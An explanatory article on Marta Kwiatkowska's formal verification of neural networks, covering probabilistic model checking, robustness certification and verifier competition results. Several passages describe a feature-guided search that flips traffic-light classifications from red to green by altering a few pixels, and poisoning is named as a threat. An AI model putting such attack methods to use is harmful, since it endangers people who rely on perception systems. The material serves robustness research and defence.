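# Marta Kwiatkowska on provable guarantees for AI and the limits of verification

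## Who Marta Kwiatkowska is and what she means by a guarantee

Marta Kwiatkowska (born 1957) is a Polish and British computer scientist at the University of Oxford. Her field is formal verification, in which an algorithm either proves that a mathematical model of a system has a stated property or finds a case where the property fails. She became known for verifying systems that involve chance, such as network protocols and heart pacemakers. Since about 2017 she has tried to apply the same standard of proof to neural networks, the programs behind most of today's AI, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer.

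She calls the result a provable guarantee, meaning a conclusion proved from a model, a specification (the exact statement of the property) and stated assumptions. Such a guarantee is stronger than any test score because it covers every case the specification describes. But it covers only those cases, so it promises less than the word "guarantee" ordinarily suggests. Much of the argument over how far proof can make AI safe is about how much the guarantee leaves out.

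Kwiatkowska studied at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, took her doctorate at Leicester in 1989 and then taught at Birmingham. In 2007 she moved to Oxford, where she was the first woman to hold a professorship in the computer science department. In 2018 she became the first woman to win the Royal Society's Milner Award, a European prize for computer science. Colleagues held a one-day symposium on her work in Lisbon in July 2026. The programme, University of Oxford's *MartaFest*, ran from a talk titled "It's all about probabilities" to one on verifying transformers, the networks inside language models, and ended with her own reflections.

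### Model checking with probabilities

Her main technique is model checking. An engineer writes a model, which lists a system's possible states and the moves between them, and a specification, which states what must always or never happen. A program then works through the model exhaustively. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes the outcome as either a proof that the system satisfies the specification or a diagnostic counterexample, such as a sequence of steps that ends in a forbidden state.

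For many systems, it is a mistake to ask for a yes-or-no answer. *Probabilistic Model Checking*, by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, points out that hardware fails, wireless channels lose messages and some protocols make random choices by design. No proof could show that a message sent over a lossy channel always arrives on time. Probabilistic model checking therefore assigns a probability to each move and computes how likely an event is. A typical property, from Kwiatkowska and Parker's *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, is that a message arrives within 5 milliseconds with probability at least 0.89.

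A toy protocol from the teaching slides of the PRISM project is small enough to check by hand. After one step, a process starts trying to send a message. At each try there are three possibilities: with probability 0.98 the message goes through and the process stops, with probability 0.01 the channel is not ready and the process waits a step, and with probability 0.01 the sending fails. After a failure the process needs one step to return to the start and another to begin trying again. Suppose the specification demands delivery within four steps with probability at least 0.99. The successful runs are these:

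- success at the first try, which takes two steps: 0.98
- one wait, then success, in three steps: 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098
- two waits, then success, in four steps: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.000098

They add up to 0.989898, just under the required 0.99, so the property is false. The counterexample is a set of failing runs whose combined probability exceeds the permitted 0.01. The run in which the first sending fails has probability 0.01, which is exactly the limit. The run in which the process waits once and then fails adds 0.0001, which puts the total over the limit.

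If the deadline moves to five steps, a failed first attempt leaves just enough time for a second. The second attempt adds 0.0098 to the probability of delivery, raising it to about 0.9997. The property "delivery within five steps has probability at least 0.99" therefore holds, and it is a provable guarantee.

The guarantee applies only to the model, though. If the real channel drops one message in ten instead of one in a hundred, the chance of delivery within five steps is about 0.988. The proof is still valid, but the real system misses its target. Kwiatkowska's definitions reflect this limit. *When to trust a self-driving car* (2019), the slides of a talk based on her Milner lecture, defines verification as "proof that the model satisfies specification" and treats modelling as a separate, earlier step of mathematical abstraction.

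Since 2001 she has led the development of PRISM, software that does these calculations for models far too large to work through by hand. According to the Royal Society's *Professor Marta Kwiatkowska FRS*, PRISM's users have found and corrected flaws in real-world protocols. In the University of Oxford interview *Redesigning complex networks with AI*, she named PRISM as the research she was proudest of and said her main motivation was turning theory into working tools.

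The pacemaker work is a good example of what she had in mind. Her group modelled the device and the heart together, then checked that the paced heart keeps to between 60 and 100 beats per minute. She explained the reason for this work in her 2019 slides, which cite a recall of 23 defective pacemaker devices, reported in 2010, in which software defects were the likely cause in six. The heart in the proof is a set of equations, but physiologists know roughly what those equations should look like and can argue about them.

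### Why neural networks worried her

Nobody can write down the equivalent for a network that recognises traffic lights. The trained network is a precise mathematical object, so in one sense the model already exists, but there is no account of why it decides as it does. In the 2019 slides Kwiatkowska described machine learning as "programming by pattern matching, not logic". A corner case in ordinary software is a condition that the programmer forgot, whereas in a trained network it is an input unlike anything in the training data, which no one can find by reading the code. She also warned that accuracy can mislead. A network that is right on 99.9% of test images may still make many errors on images very similar to the ones it gets right.

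Researchers had already shown that such errors exist. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network misclassify it, even though the network classified the original correctly. Kwiatkowska's winter 2017 article *Are we safe in self-driving cars?* shows a photograph of a red traffic light in Oxford. YOLO, a widely used object-recognition network, identified the light correctly, but it classified the picture as an oven after 11 white pixels were added.

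She responded by asking for proof instead of more examples. She presented the idea in a keynote at the Computer Aided Verification conference (CAV) in Heidelberg in July 2017, based on *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), which she wrote with Xiaowei Huang, Sen Wang and Min Wu. She aimed to prove automatically that no adversarial example exists in a neighbourhood of a given image, so that the network's decision on that image is safe in a defined sense. She acknowledged that this was difficult because model checking for neural networks then had little theory behind it and the networks had millions of parameters.

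### The traffic-light study

The experiment she has cited most often since then looks for failures but does not prove their absence. In *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) wanted a method that needs only a network's answers and no knowledge of its internals. Their algorithm picks out the visually prominent parts of an image with a standard computer-vision technique, then treats the search for an adversarial example as a game between two players. One player chooses a prominent feature, and the other chooses pixels within it and how to change them. The smaller the total change that fools the network, the higher the reward. A tree search like those used in game-playing programs tries many sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones.

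They ran it on the winning entry in a public challenge set by the company Nexar, which had released more than 18,000 dashboard-camera images labelled red, green or no traffic light. Each input to the network consists of 37,632 numbers (112 by 112 pixels, with three colour values each). On 1,000 images, the search needed to alter 4.85 of those numbers on average to change the network's answer, and it took 0.303 seconds per image. The researchers then tested only changes to green, the dangerous direction. They excluded the images that the network already classified as green, and the search changed the answer to green for all 500 that remained, altering 3.23 numbers and taking 0.21 seconds on average. In some cases, altering one pixel was enough to change the answer from red to green, with 95% confidence.

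In *When to trust AI*, a lecture in Warsaw, Kwiatkowska (2023) summarised the result as a fall in accuracy from 95% to 0%, with about three pixels changed per image. The original paper gives the winner's accuracy only as "above 90%" and counts colour values, not pixels, so the two sets of figures are consistent but not interchangeable. More importantly, the 0% is the accuracy on images that an algorithm altered to defeat the network, so it doesn't estimate how often a car would misread a light by accident.

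Wicker and colleagues acknowledged that the examples are "somewhat artificial", because the controller of a real car would draw on other sensors before it acted. Changing a single pixel also requires access to the image after the camera has taken it. Another group had argued that adversarial examples are a curiosity because they stop working when the camera moves. In a test that partly answers these objections, Wicker and colleagues printed an altered Oxford photograph, photographed the print from several angles and distances, and found that YOLO still mistook the traffic lights for ovens, microwaves or television screens. The test shows that moving the camera doesn't always correct the error, but it doesn't demonstrate an attack on a real traffic light.

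The more serious limitation for Kwiatkowska's purposes is that, although a successful search proves a network is fragile at that point, a failed search proves nothing unless it has provably covered every possibility. Her Warsaw slides describe this kind of search as "good for attacks, no safety guarantees". The 2017 paper gives conditions under which an exhaustive search would amount to a proof, but reports that the researchers had "not yet found a network that is safe".

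### From PRISM to learned systems

Kwiatkowska connected probabilistic model checking to machine learning in the Lovelace Lecture of 5 May 2021, which she gave as a medallist of BCS, the British professional body for computing. The connection needed explaining because PRISM works on states and probabilities, and an image classifier has neither in any obvious form. *Probabilistic model checking for the data-rich world*, the BCS synopsis, begins with the point that computer scientists developed methods of proof based on logic because software faults can be disastrous. Many systems, however, use randomness or operate in an uncertain environment. Kwiatkowska argued that systems that learn from data belong in the same group, since their decisions have a natural Bayesian interpretation in which the data make some hypotheses more probable and others less. For all of these systems, "logic no longer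 suffices, and we must reason with probability". She argued that probabilistic model checking therefore has the potential to give probabilistic guarantees of robustness for machine learning.

Her 2019 slides show what such a guarantee might look like. To demand that no adversarial example exist near an input is too strict, she argued there. One can ask instead that the probability of one existing be small:

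Prob(there is a *y* in the region around *x* with *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*y*), given the data *D*) ≤ ε

Here *f* is the network, *x* is the original input and ε is the acceptable risk. The formula applies to Bayesian neural networks. Their weights are probability distributions rather than fixed numbers, so their predictions come with a measure of uncertainty.

The formula has the same form as the one for the message protocol, where the permitted risk was 0.01, but the probability means something different. An engineer can measure a channel's failure rate by counting lost messages, so a 1% bound there is a claim about how often messages are lost. Here the probability expresses what remains unknown about the right weights after training, so a 1% bound is a claim about how far the data have settled the matter, given what the designers assumed about the weights before they saw any data. The Lovelace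 synopsis is worded fairly carefully on this point, using "potential" rather than claiming a result.

### What a guarantee has to do with trust

Outside technical conferences, Kwiatkowska has usually framed the problem as one of trust. In the Warsaw lecture of September 2023, she defined trust as a willingness to depend on another party and to be vulnerable to what that party does. She added that it is subjective, quickly lost and hard to rebuild. On this definition, more trust is not automatically better. According to the press agency Science in Poland, she said in an earlier talk in Cambridge that some drivers come close to panic when their car's autopilot is on, while others doze off behind the wheel against the manufacturer's instructions. She has put more emphasis on the danger of too much trust. She told an interviewer for LGfL's *Marta Kwiatkowska* that people are prone to over-trust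 robots, and that misplaced trust can be catastrophic for those who rely on them.

For Kwiatkowska, the job of engineering is to match people's reliance on a system to what it can actually do. In the Warsaw slides, she asks who or what people are supposed to trust, and who is responsible. She calls for accountability, appropriate regulation and evidence, including evidence after a failure to establish what went wrong. A proof is one piece of evidence in a larger process of safety assurance. It cannot make anyone trust a car, and it doesn't justify trusting the car beyond the property proved.

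She has also tried to make trust itself verifiable. Kwiatkowska's *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Human-Robot Interactions* describes a probabilistic logic with statements such as "agent A has 99% trust in agent B's ability", which a model checker can evaluate. This applies the PRISM programme to people. It has the same weakness as the message protocol, but in a much harder setting, because someone has to supply a credible model of what a person believes and intends.

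It can be hard even to say what the safe behaviour is. In a 2025 interview with Maciej Kawecki, according to an automatic summary by TubeGraph, Kwiatkowska discussed driverless taxis in San Francisco that stop when they meet a situation they cannot handle. A stopped taxi can block an ambulance, even though stopping seems cautious.

The emphasis in her lecture titles shifted over time. Her talks for general audiences were about trusting first a robot (the Hay Festival, May 2017), then a self-driving car (the Milner lecture, November 2018), and later AI as a whole (Warsaw, 2023). In her titles for specialists, "safety verification" in 2017 gave way to the more confident "provable guarantees". The lecture list in University of Oxford's *Marta Kwiatkowska* has nine talks with that phrase in the title between July 2019 and February 2022, including her keynotes at the CONCUR conference in 2019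 and the ASE conference in 2020.

In *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, presented in Amsterdam in May 2025, Kwiatkowska complained that AI researchers concentrate on performance although high-stakes uses need proof, and asked: "formal verification to the rescue?" Her keynote that October at ECAI, the European conference on AI, also had a question in its title, "Provably Robust Artificial Intelligence? A Formal Methods Perspective". Its abstract, in ECAI's *Keynote Speakers*, still describes formal methods as well placed to provide the assurance that AI needs. But the list of threats had grown since the traffic-light example to include poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and strategic behaviour by other agents. A proof about the neighbourhood of a single image does not address either of these threats.

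## What can be proved about a trained network

In invited papers from 2019 and 2020, Kwiatkowska distinguishes searching for adversarial examples from ruling them out. In *Safety Verification for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2019), written for the CONCUR conference, she counts her own group's traffic-light search among the heuristic methods, which give no guarantee when they find nothing. Verification can give a guarantee but takes much more computation. She notes that researchers had therefore also developed tests that aim for high coverage instead of proof.

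*Safety and Robustness for Deep Learning with Provable Guarantees*, the abstract of Kwiatkowska's 2020 keynote at the software engineering conference ASE, proposes computing lower and upper bounds on the outputs that a set of inputs can produce. This gives such a guarantee without computing everything exactly. The methods are "anytime", meaning that a user can stop them at any point and still have valid bounds, and running them longer gives tighter ones.

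### Robustness as a formula

A classifier computes one score for each class, *f*₁(*x*), *f*₂(*x*) and so on, and its decision is the class with the highest score. Suppose the correct label of an image *x* is *y*. In the definition that Kwiatkowska and Zhang use, the network is locally robust at *x* for a distance ε if:

for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε, the class with the highest score *f*ᵢ(*x*′) is *y*

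The double bars stand for a distance, which can be defined in several ways. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input values. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, so a limit on it allows a small change to every pixel at once.

The maximal safe radius is the largest distance for which the decision stays the same:

MSR(*x*) = the largest ε such that *f* gives *x* and every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε the same class

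An adversarial example at distance 3 shows that the radius is at most 3, and a proof of robustness at distance 1 shows that it is at least 1, so the attack and the proof together place it between 1 and 3.

Both definitions concern a single input. The CONCUR paper notes that researchers usually estimate global robustness by averaging local robustness over a test set. This average estimates robustness for inputs like those in the test set, but does not prove it for all inputs.

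Local robustness is a special case of a more general statement:

for every *x*, if *x* satisfies the precondition, then *f*(*x*) satisfies the postcondition

For robustness, the precondition is "within ε of this image" and the postcondition is "the correct class has the highest score". Other properties can be written the same way. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which Kwiatkowska co-wrote, uses the example of a small network that assigns cars to four parking lots. The precondition is that the car is in the first quadrant, and the postcondition is that the network picks the first lot.

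A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always reaches a correct yes or no. A guarantee requires soundness. A sound but incomplete verifier is still useful, though it will sometimes return "unknown" for a true property.

### A grid and a game

Even a tiny region around an image contains infinitely many inputs if pixel values are treated as real numbers, so no program can try them all. One solution is to use a limit on how fast the network's scores can change. A network is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant *K* such that moving the input by a distance *d* changes the output by at most *K* × *d*. Suppose that at some point the correct class leads every other class by 0.5, and that this lead can shrink by at most 10 per unit of distance. The decision then cannot change within 0.05 of that point, so one evaluation covers all the inputs within that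 distance. A program can therefore check only the points of a grid fine enough that every input in the region is close to one of them.

The trouble is the number of grid points. With ten positions for each input value, an input of *n* values needs 10ⁿ points, and an image has thousands of values. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, searched the grid by adapting the two-player game from the traffic-light study, in which one player chooses a feature of the image and the other changes it. They ran two searches on this game:

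- Monte Carlo tree search samples promising moves. Each closer adversarial example it finds lowers the upper bound on the maximal safe radius.
- A* search tries the smallest changes first. Once it has ruled out every change up to a certain size, the lower bound rises to that size.

The method needs only a Lipschitz constant, not the network's architecture or weights. The certificate would be invalid if that constant were too small, while an overestimate wastes time by making the grid finer than necessary.

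Kwiatkowska and Zhang show the result for a German "keep right" sign. The lower bound reached 1.463 in L2 distance and the best upper bound was about 3. So no change smaller than 1.463 alters the decision, some change of about 3 does, and the distances in between were unresolved when the search stopped. The lower bound proves that the decision is safe only against quite small changes. If colour values run from 0 to 1, switching two values from one extreme to the other is a distance of about 1.41, which is within the bound, but changing a hundred values by 0.15 each is a distance of 1.5, which is outside it.

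### Pushing bounds through the layers

Most current verifiers look inside the network instead. They start with the range of allowed inputs and work out, layer by layer, what range of values each neuron can take. Kwiatkowska and Zhang illustrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. Its neurons use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

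- *z*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) and *z*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)
- *z*₃ = ReLU(*z*₁ + 3*z*₂) and *z*₄ = ReLU(−*z*₁ + 2*z*₂)
- *y*₁ = *z*₃ and *y*₂ = −2*z*₃ − *z*₄

The task is to prove that *y*₁ ≥ *y*₂ whenever *x*₁ and *x*₂ both lie between −1 and 1.

Plain intervals are enough to prove the property. Both *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂ lie between −2 and 2, so *z*₁ and *z*₂ lie between 0 and 2. Then *z*₃ lies between 0 and 2 + 3 × 2 = 8, and *z*₄ lies between 0 and 4. Therefore *y*₁ is never below 0 and *y*₂ is never above 0, so the property holds for every input in the square.

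The upper bound of 8 is too high, however, because intervals treat the two neurons as independent. *z*₁ and *z*₂ cannot both equal 2, because *z*₁ = 2 requires *x*₂ = 1 and *z*₂ = 2 requires *x*₂ = −1.

Linear relaxation keeps some of the connection by replacing each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. When the input *h* of a ReLU runs from −2 to 2, the line *h*/2 + 1 is never below the ReLU. This gives:

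*z*₁ ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + 1

*z*₂ ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1

*z*₁ + 3*z*₂ ≤ 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 4 ≤ 7

The true maximum of *z*₃ is 6, at *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = −1, where *z*₁ is 0 and *z*₂ is 2. Intervals give an upper bound of 8, and linear relaxation gives 7.

The slack doesn't prevent a proof that *y*₁ ≥ *y*₂, because that proof depends only on the signs. But if the specification said that *y*₁ never exceeds 6.5, both methods would return "unknown", even though the specification is true. In a deep network the slack builds up from layer to layer, and verification researchers call the resulting bounds loose.

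### Exact solving, and branch and bound

An exact method avoids the slack by describing the network completely and using a solver to search for a counterexample. Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative gets a switch. For *z*₁, one setting means that *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 0 and *z*₁ = 0, and the other means that *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 0 and *z*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂. The small network needs three switches, because the input of *z*₃ is never negative. The user then adds the negation of the property, *y*₁ < *y*₂. The solver shows that no values satisfy all the constraints, so the property holds.

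This method is sound and complete, but the number of combinations doubles with each added switch, so three switches have eight and *n* switches have 2ⁿ. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) made exact solving more practical in *Reluplex*, with a solver that lets some neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only when repeated repairs fail.

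Branch and bound combines case-splitting with fast bounds. To prove that *y*₁ never exceeds 6.5, split the problem on the sign of *x*₁ + *x*₂:

- If it is positive or zero, *z*₁ is exactly *x*₁ + *x*₂. With the relaxed bound on *z*₂, *z*₁ + 3*z*₂ is at most 2.5*x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂ + 3, which is at most 6.
- If it is negative, *z*₁ is 0, and 3*z*₂ is at most 1.5*x*₁ − 1.5*x*₂ + 3, which is again at most 6.

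One split lowers the bound to the true maximum and proves the property. Splitting on the sign of *x*₁ − *x*₂ instead would have left the bound at 7 in one of the two cases. Much of the research on verifiers therefore concerns choosing good splits. A program that keeps splitting will eventually determine whether each ReLU is active or inactive, so the method can be complete, but in the worst case it must check exponentially many cases.

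### Working backwards from the output

In *Probabilistic Verification for Neural Networks*, the summary of a January 2026 course, Kwiatkowska (2026) explains that most methods bound a network's outputs, which can give loose results. Her more recent work instead verifies the preimage, the set of inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. For a network that steers a car, the preimage of "drive left" is every situation in which the network would steer left.

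The preimage supports a more informative kind of property. Zhang and colleagues call a property quantitative if it requires at least a proportion *p* of the inputs to have an acceptable output:

volume of the inputs with an acceptable output ÷ volume of all the inputs ≥ *p*

An ordinary verifier that finds one adversarial example reports that the region is not safe and stops, but a quantitative verifier can go on to prove that, for example, 90% of the region is safe.

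Computing a preimage exactly requires dividing the inputs into pieces on which the network is linear. The small network above already needs 16 pieces, and each additional undecided ReLU can double the number. PREMAP approximates the preimage instead. It finds a linear function that is never above the quantity of interest, then keeps the inputs for which that function is positive or zero. These inputs form a polytope (a flat-sided region), and all of them provably have the property. PREMAP then splits the input region and repeats the calculation on each part, so the certified area grows. It can also compute an outer approximation, which contains every input with the property and possibly some without it.

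Kwiatkowska and Zhang applied the inner approximation to their small network and asked for a proof that *y*₁ ≥ *y*₂ on at least 90% of the square. After one split along *x*₁, the method certified 94.3% of it. The property actually holds for every input, because *y*₁ − *y*₂ = 3*z*₃ + *z*₄, and neither *z*₃ nor *z*₄ can be negative. The method failed to certify the remaining 5.7% only because it uses an approximation.

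Any line α*h* with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound for an undecided ReLU, but some slopes certify many more inputs than others. With slope 1 for *z*₁ and *z*₂ and slope 0 for *z*₄, the linear function is 12*x*₁ − 6*x*₂, which certifies only half the square. With slope 0 for all three, the function is 0 everywhere and certifies the whole square immediately. PREMAP searches for good slopes automatically but is not guaranteed to find the best ones. A result of 94.3% therefore means "at least 94.3%", and the remaining 5.7% of inputs do not necessarily fail.

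Real inputs are also not spread evenly over a region, so a proportion of its volume isn't a failure rate in use. The follow-up, *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025), partly addresses this by letting users weight some inputs more heavily. It also makes certification practical for convolutional networks, the standard design for images, but leaves transformers and larger convolutional networks to future work.

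### How large a network can be verified

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size. This result concerns the worst case and does not establish how hard it is to verify the networks people actually train.

Early results were modest. Reluplex handled networks with 300 ReLUs, about ten times as many as earlier exact methods could. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, which Kwiatkowska and her co-authors presented the same year, introduced a layer-by-layer search that ran on VGG16, a large image classifier, but only by examining a few dimensions at a time. The paper reports that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of features and is "prohibitive" for larger images.

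In her May 2025 slides, Kwiatkowska reported much progress, with linear relaxation and similar methods performing best. But she still listed "scaling, loose bounds and complex architectures" as a problem, and wrote that the use of certification was lagging behind the growing complexity of models.

The annual competition for neural network verifiers, VNN-COMP, gives a way to check this judgement. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 sets, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track,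 with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on five of the sets show how uneven the progress is:

| Problem set | Size of each network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 300 neurons | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classification (VGG16) | 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
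| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million parameters | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Hard cases from networks trained to be certifiable | not stated | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks in 2017. Some of the verification problems on these networks originally took days, and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

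How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The vision transformers have roughly 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG16, yet the winner left more than a third of their problems unsettled. This is partly because the organisers of that set had removed the problems that a basic method could solve. But transformers also contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU, which supports Kwiatkowska's point about complex architectures. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result calls for caution because ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere in the main track, and the set contains few if any known counterexamples that could expose a false proof.

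The traffic signs are closest to Kwiatkowska's own example, and no tool proved any property there. The networks were unusual in having weights restricted to +1 and −1, so the result doesn't carry over to every sign classifier. Still, for most of the problems, the proof failed because the property was false, not because the verifier was too weak.

Training a network with verification in mind makes it easier to verify but somewhat less accurate. For one network that classifies small photographs, Ladner and colleagues report 83.5% accuracy on ordinary test images. For 66.0% of the images, the verifier could also prove that the answer stays correct when each colour value changes by up to 2/255 of its range. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, was 57.2% accurate, and the verifier could prove that its answer stays correct under those larger changes for 35.5% of the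 images.

A certificate also depends on the software that produced it, because a program can implement a sound algorithm badly. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 main track gave at least one incorrect result or invalid counterexample, including the winner, which had one. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors in the main track. Two researchers had the AI coding agent Claude Code write it over two months. Rounding is another difficulty, because many verifiers model the network using exact real numbers, while the network runs on rounded ones. The organisers' long-term goal is for every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, so that users no longer have to trust the verifier.

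None of the problem sets the organisers describe requires a proof about a large language model. The closest is a set of 1,080 problems about recognising certain sentences, such as a user asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that takes those numbers as input. The winner settled all 1,080 problems, but the proofs cover only the classifier, not the language model that produces its input.

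## What the proofs leave out

A faster verifier would settle more problems, but it would still prove only the property it was given. Kwiatkowska and Zhang list seven open challenges for certification, and only two concern network size and the trade-off between speed and precision. The others concern how to measure similarity, the supply of correct labels, uncertainty, learning robust networks, and systems with many parts.

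### Distance and meaning

A robustness proof covers every image within a set distance of the original, on the assumption that nearby images look the same to a person. Distance only roughly measures how similar two images look. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left can change thousands of colour values without anyone noticing. In the Warsaw slides, Kwiatkowska calls such distances a "proxy" and notes that a measure better suited to images is hard to work with. Kwiatkowska and Zhang want proofs about real-world changes, such as moving objects and different lighting.

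The mismatch is worse for text. A network receives each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Researchers adapted the definition of robustness used for images, requiring the network's decision to stay the same for all embeddings within a small distance of the original. In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) object that almost none of those nearby embeddings correspond to a word, so a proof can fail because of an input that nobody could type. Replacing words one at a time also covers very little of language. A network that is robust around "the movie was good" should handle "the film was good", but that doesn't guarantee it will handle "an enjoyable thriller". And because embeddings place words with similar uses close together, "good" and "bad" can be neighbours. Training a network to ignore small distances may then teach it to ignore the difference between those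 two words.

They tested this on small networks, with about 40,000 parameters each, that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They trained some in the ordinary way and others with interval bounds, to make them robust to small changes in the embeddings. The ordinary networks were about 90% accurate on the standard test set. The researchers then used templates to build sentences containing negation, a mixture of praise and criticism, or sarcasm. On negation, fully connected networks scored 40% with ordinary training and 39% or 42% with robust training, depending on its strength. Guessing would score about 50%. On mixed sentiment, robust training lowered the same networks' accuracy from 47% to below 30%. It improved convolutional networks on negation, but only from 38% to about the level of guessing.

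The templates were harder than natural text. On negated sentences that other researchers had collected, the fully connected networks scored 63% with ordinary training and between 61% and 65% with robust training, so robustness in the usual sense still gave no clear benefit.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose *semantic robustness* instead. It starts from a linguistic rule, such as "negate the sentence", that generates new texts from an old one. If *p* is the network's performance on the ordinary task and *p*′ its average performance on the new texts, the network is semantically robust to the rule when:

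*p*′ ≥ *p* − τ

Here τ is a small tolerance. Local robustness requires the answer to stay the same, whereas semantic robustness requires it to stay correct, and a negation usually reverses the correct answer.

This definition is closer to what people want from a language model, but the researchers tested for semantic robustness instead of proving it. Testing requires someone to know the right answer for every generated text. BERT, a language model pretrained extensively on text, did best. It was no more accurate than the small networks on the standard test set, but it scored 79% on negation, 70% on mixed sentiment and about 85% on sarcasm. The researchers suspected that pretraining was the main reason. In her May 2025 slides, Kwiatkowska still listed "semantic methods, not pixel-based perturbations" among the things the field needs.

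### Putting a probability on safety

Kwiatkowska considers it too strict to demand that no adversarial example exist, so she uses a Bayesian neural network to bound the probability of one. Her 2019 CONCUR paper describes an early way to do this. Each random draw from the distribution over weights gives an ordinary network, which an ordinary verifier can check. The share of draws that pass estimates the probability that there is no adversarial example, with a statistical margin of error.

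Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, compute bounds that hold with certainty. For a region *T* of inputs and a set *S* of acceptable outputs, they define:

P_safe(*T*, *S*) = Prob(*f*ʷ(*x*) is in *S* for every *x* in *T*)

The probability is over the weights *w*, given the training data. If P_safe is 0.98, a network with weights drawn from that distribution has a 98% chance of behaving acceptably on the whole region.

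In use, however, a Bayesian network averages the predictions of all these networks. Wicker and colleagues therefore define another property, decision robustness, which requires the averaged decision to be acceptable everywhere in *T*. Decision robustness can hold when P_safe is low and fail when it is high. Suppose there are two classes and three equally likely networks. Each network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, except in one small area where it gives 0.1, and these areas don't overlap. No network is robust, so P_safe is 0. But the average never falls below (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.63, so the averaged decision is always right. If instead 98% of the networks give the correct class 0.51 at some point and the rest give it almost nothing, P_safe can be 0.98 while the average is just under 0.5 and the decision is wrong.

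To bound P_safe, the program draws a set of weights and puts a small box around it. It then passes the whole box and the whole region of inputs through the layers together, using interval or linear bounds. If every possible output is acceptable, every network in the box is robust, and the program adds the box's probability to the lower bound. Boxes in which every network provably fails give an upper bound in the same way. The bounds are valid whichever weights are drawn, though unlucky draws can make them loose.

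The most thorough test was of a system that advises an aircraft which way to turn when another approaches. It consists of 40 small Bayesian networks. Each has only four inputs, so the researchers could divide the entire input space into about 1.8 million regions. They called a region safe if P_safe was above 0.98 and unsafe if it was below 0.05. About 74% of the regions were safe, 21% unsafe and 6% undecided. The system was 92% accurate, and the researchers concluded that roughly 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust. The 18% is the difference between 92% and 74%, so it includes undecided regions. Advice to turn sharply had the lowest share of regions certified safe, at 53% to 55%, which the researchers attributed to a shortage of training examples.

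Researchers can also prove that a Bayesian neural network's prediction will stay uncertain. For a picture of a nonsense traffic sign, Wicker and colleagues proved that no class could reach a probability of 0.75, even if every colour value changed by up to 2/255 of its range. A car could be programmed to treat such a prediction as "don't know".

The traffic-sign network had 471,000 parameters and distinguished only two classes. Kwiatkowska and Zhang wrote in 2023 that these methods "do not scale beyond small networks", and Kwiatkowska still reported limited scalability in her 2025 slides, this time on medical images. Every certificate also refers to an approximation, because nobody can compute the exact distribution over the weights of a realistic network. Kwiatkowska and Zhang warn that the standard approximations tend to understate uncertainty, so an overconfident network could receive a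 certificate with too high a probability.

### Averages can hide the bad cases

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, including Kwiatkowska, were concerned that a good average can hide a minority of confident mistakes. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) therefore uses a measure from finance, conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst cases, such as the worst quarter. The paper applies it to the probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct class. This margin runs from −1 (confidently right) to 1 (confidently wrong), and a positive value means an error.

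A network that reads handwritten digits stayed close to −1 even in the worst quarter of cases. A network that classifies pictures of clothing passed on average and failed badly below the average:

| Change to the images | All cases | Worst half | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on every pixel | −0.191 | 0.443 | 0.885 |
| Rotation by up to 15° | −0.119 | 0.525 | 0.964 |
| Contrast | −0.152 | 0.562 | 0.849 |

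Each figure is accurate to within 0.1 with high statistical confidence. Changes in rotation and contrast are also more like the changes that occur in camera images in practice than changes measured by pixel distance are.

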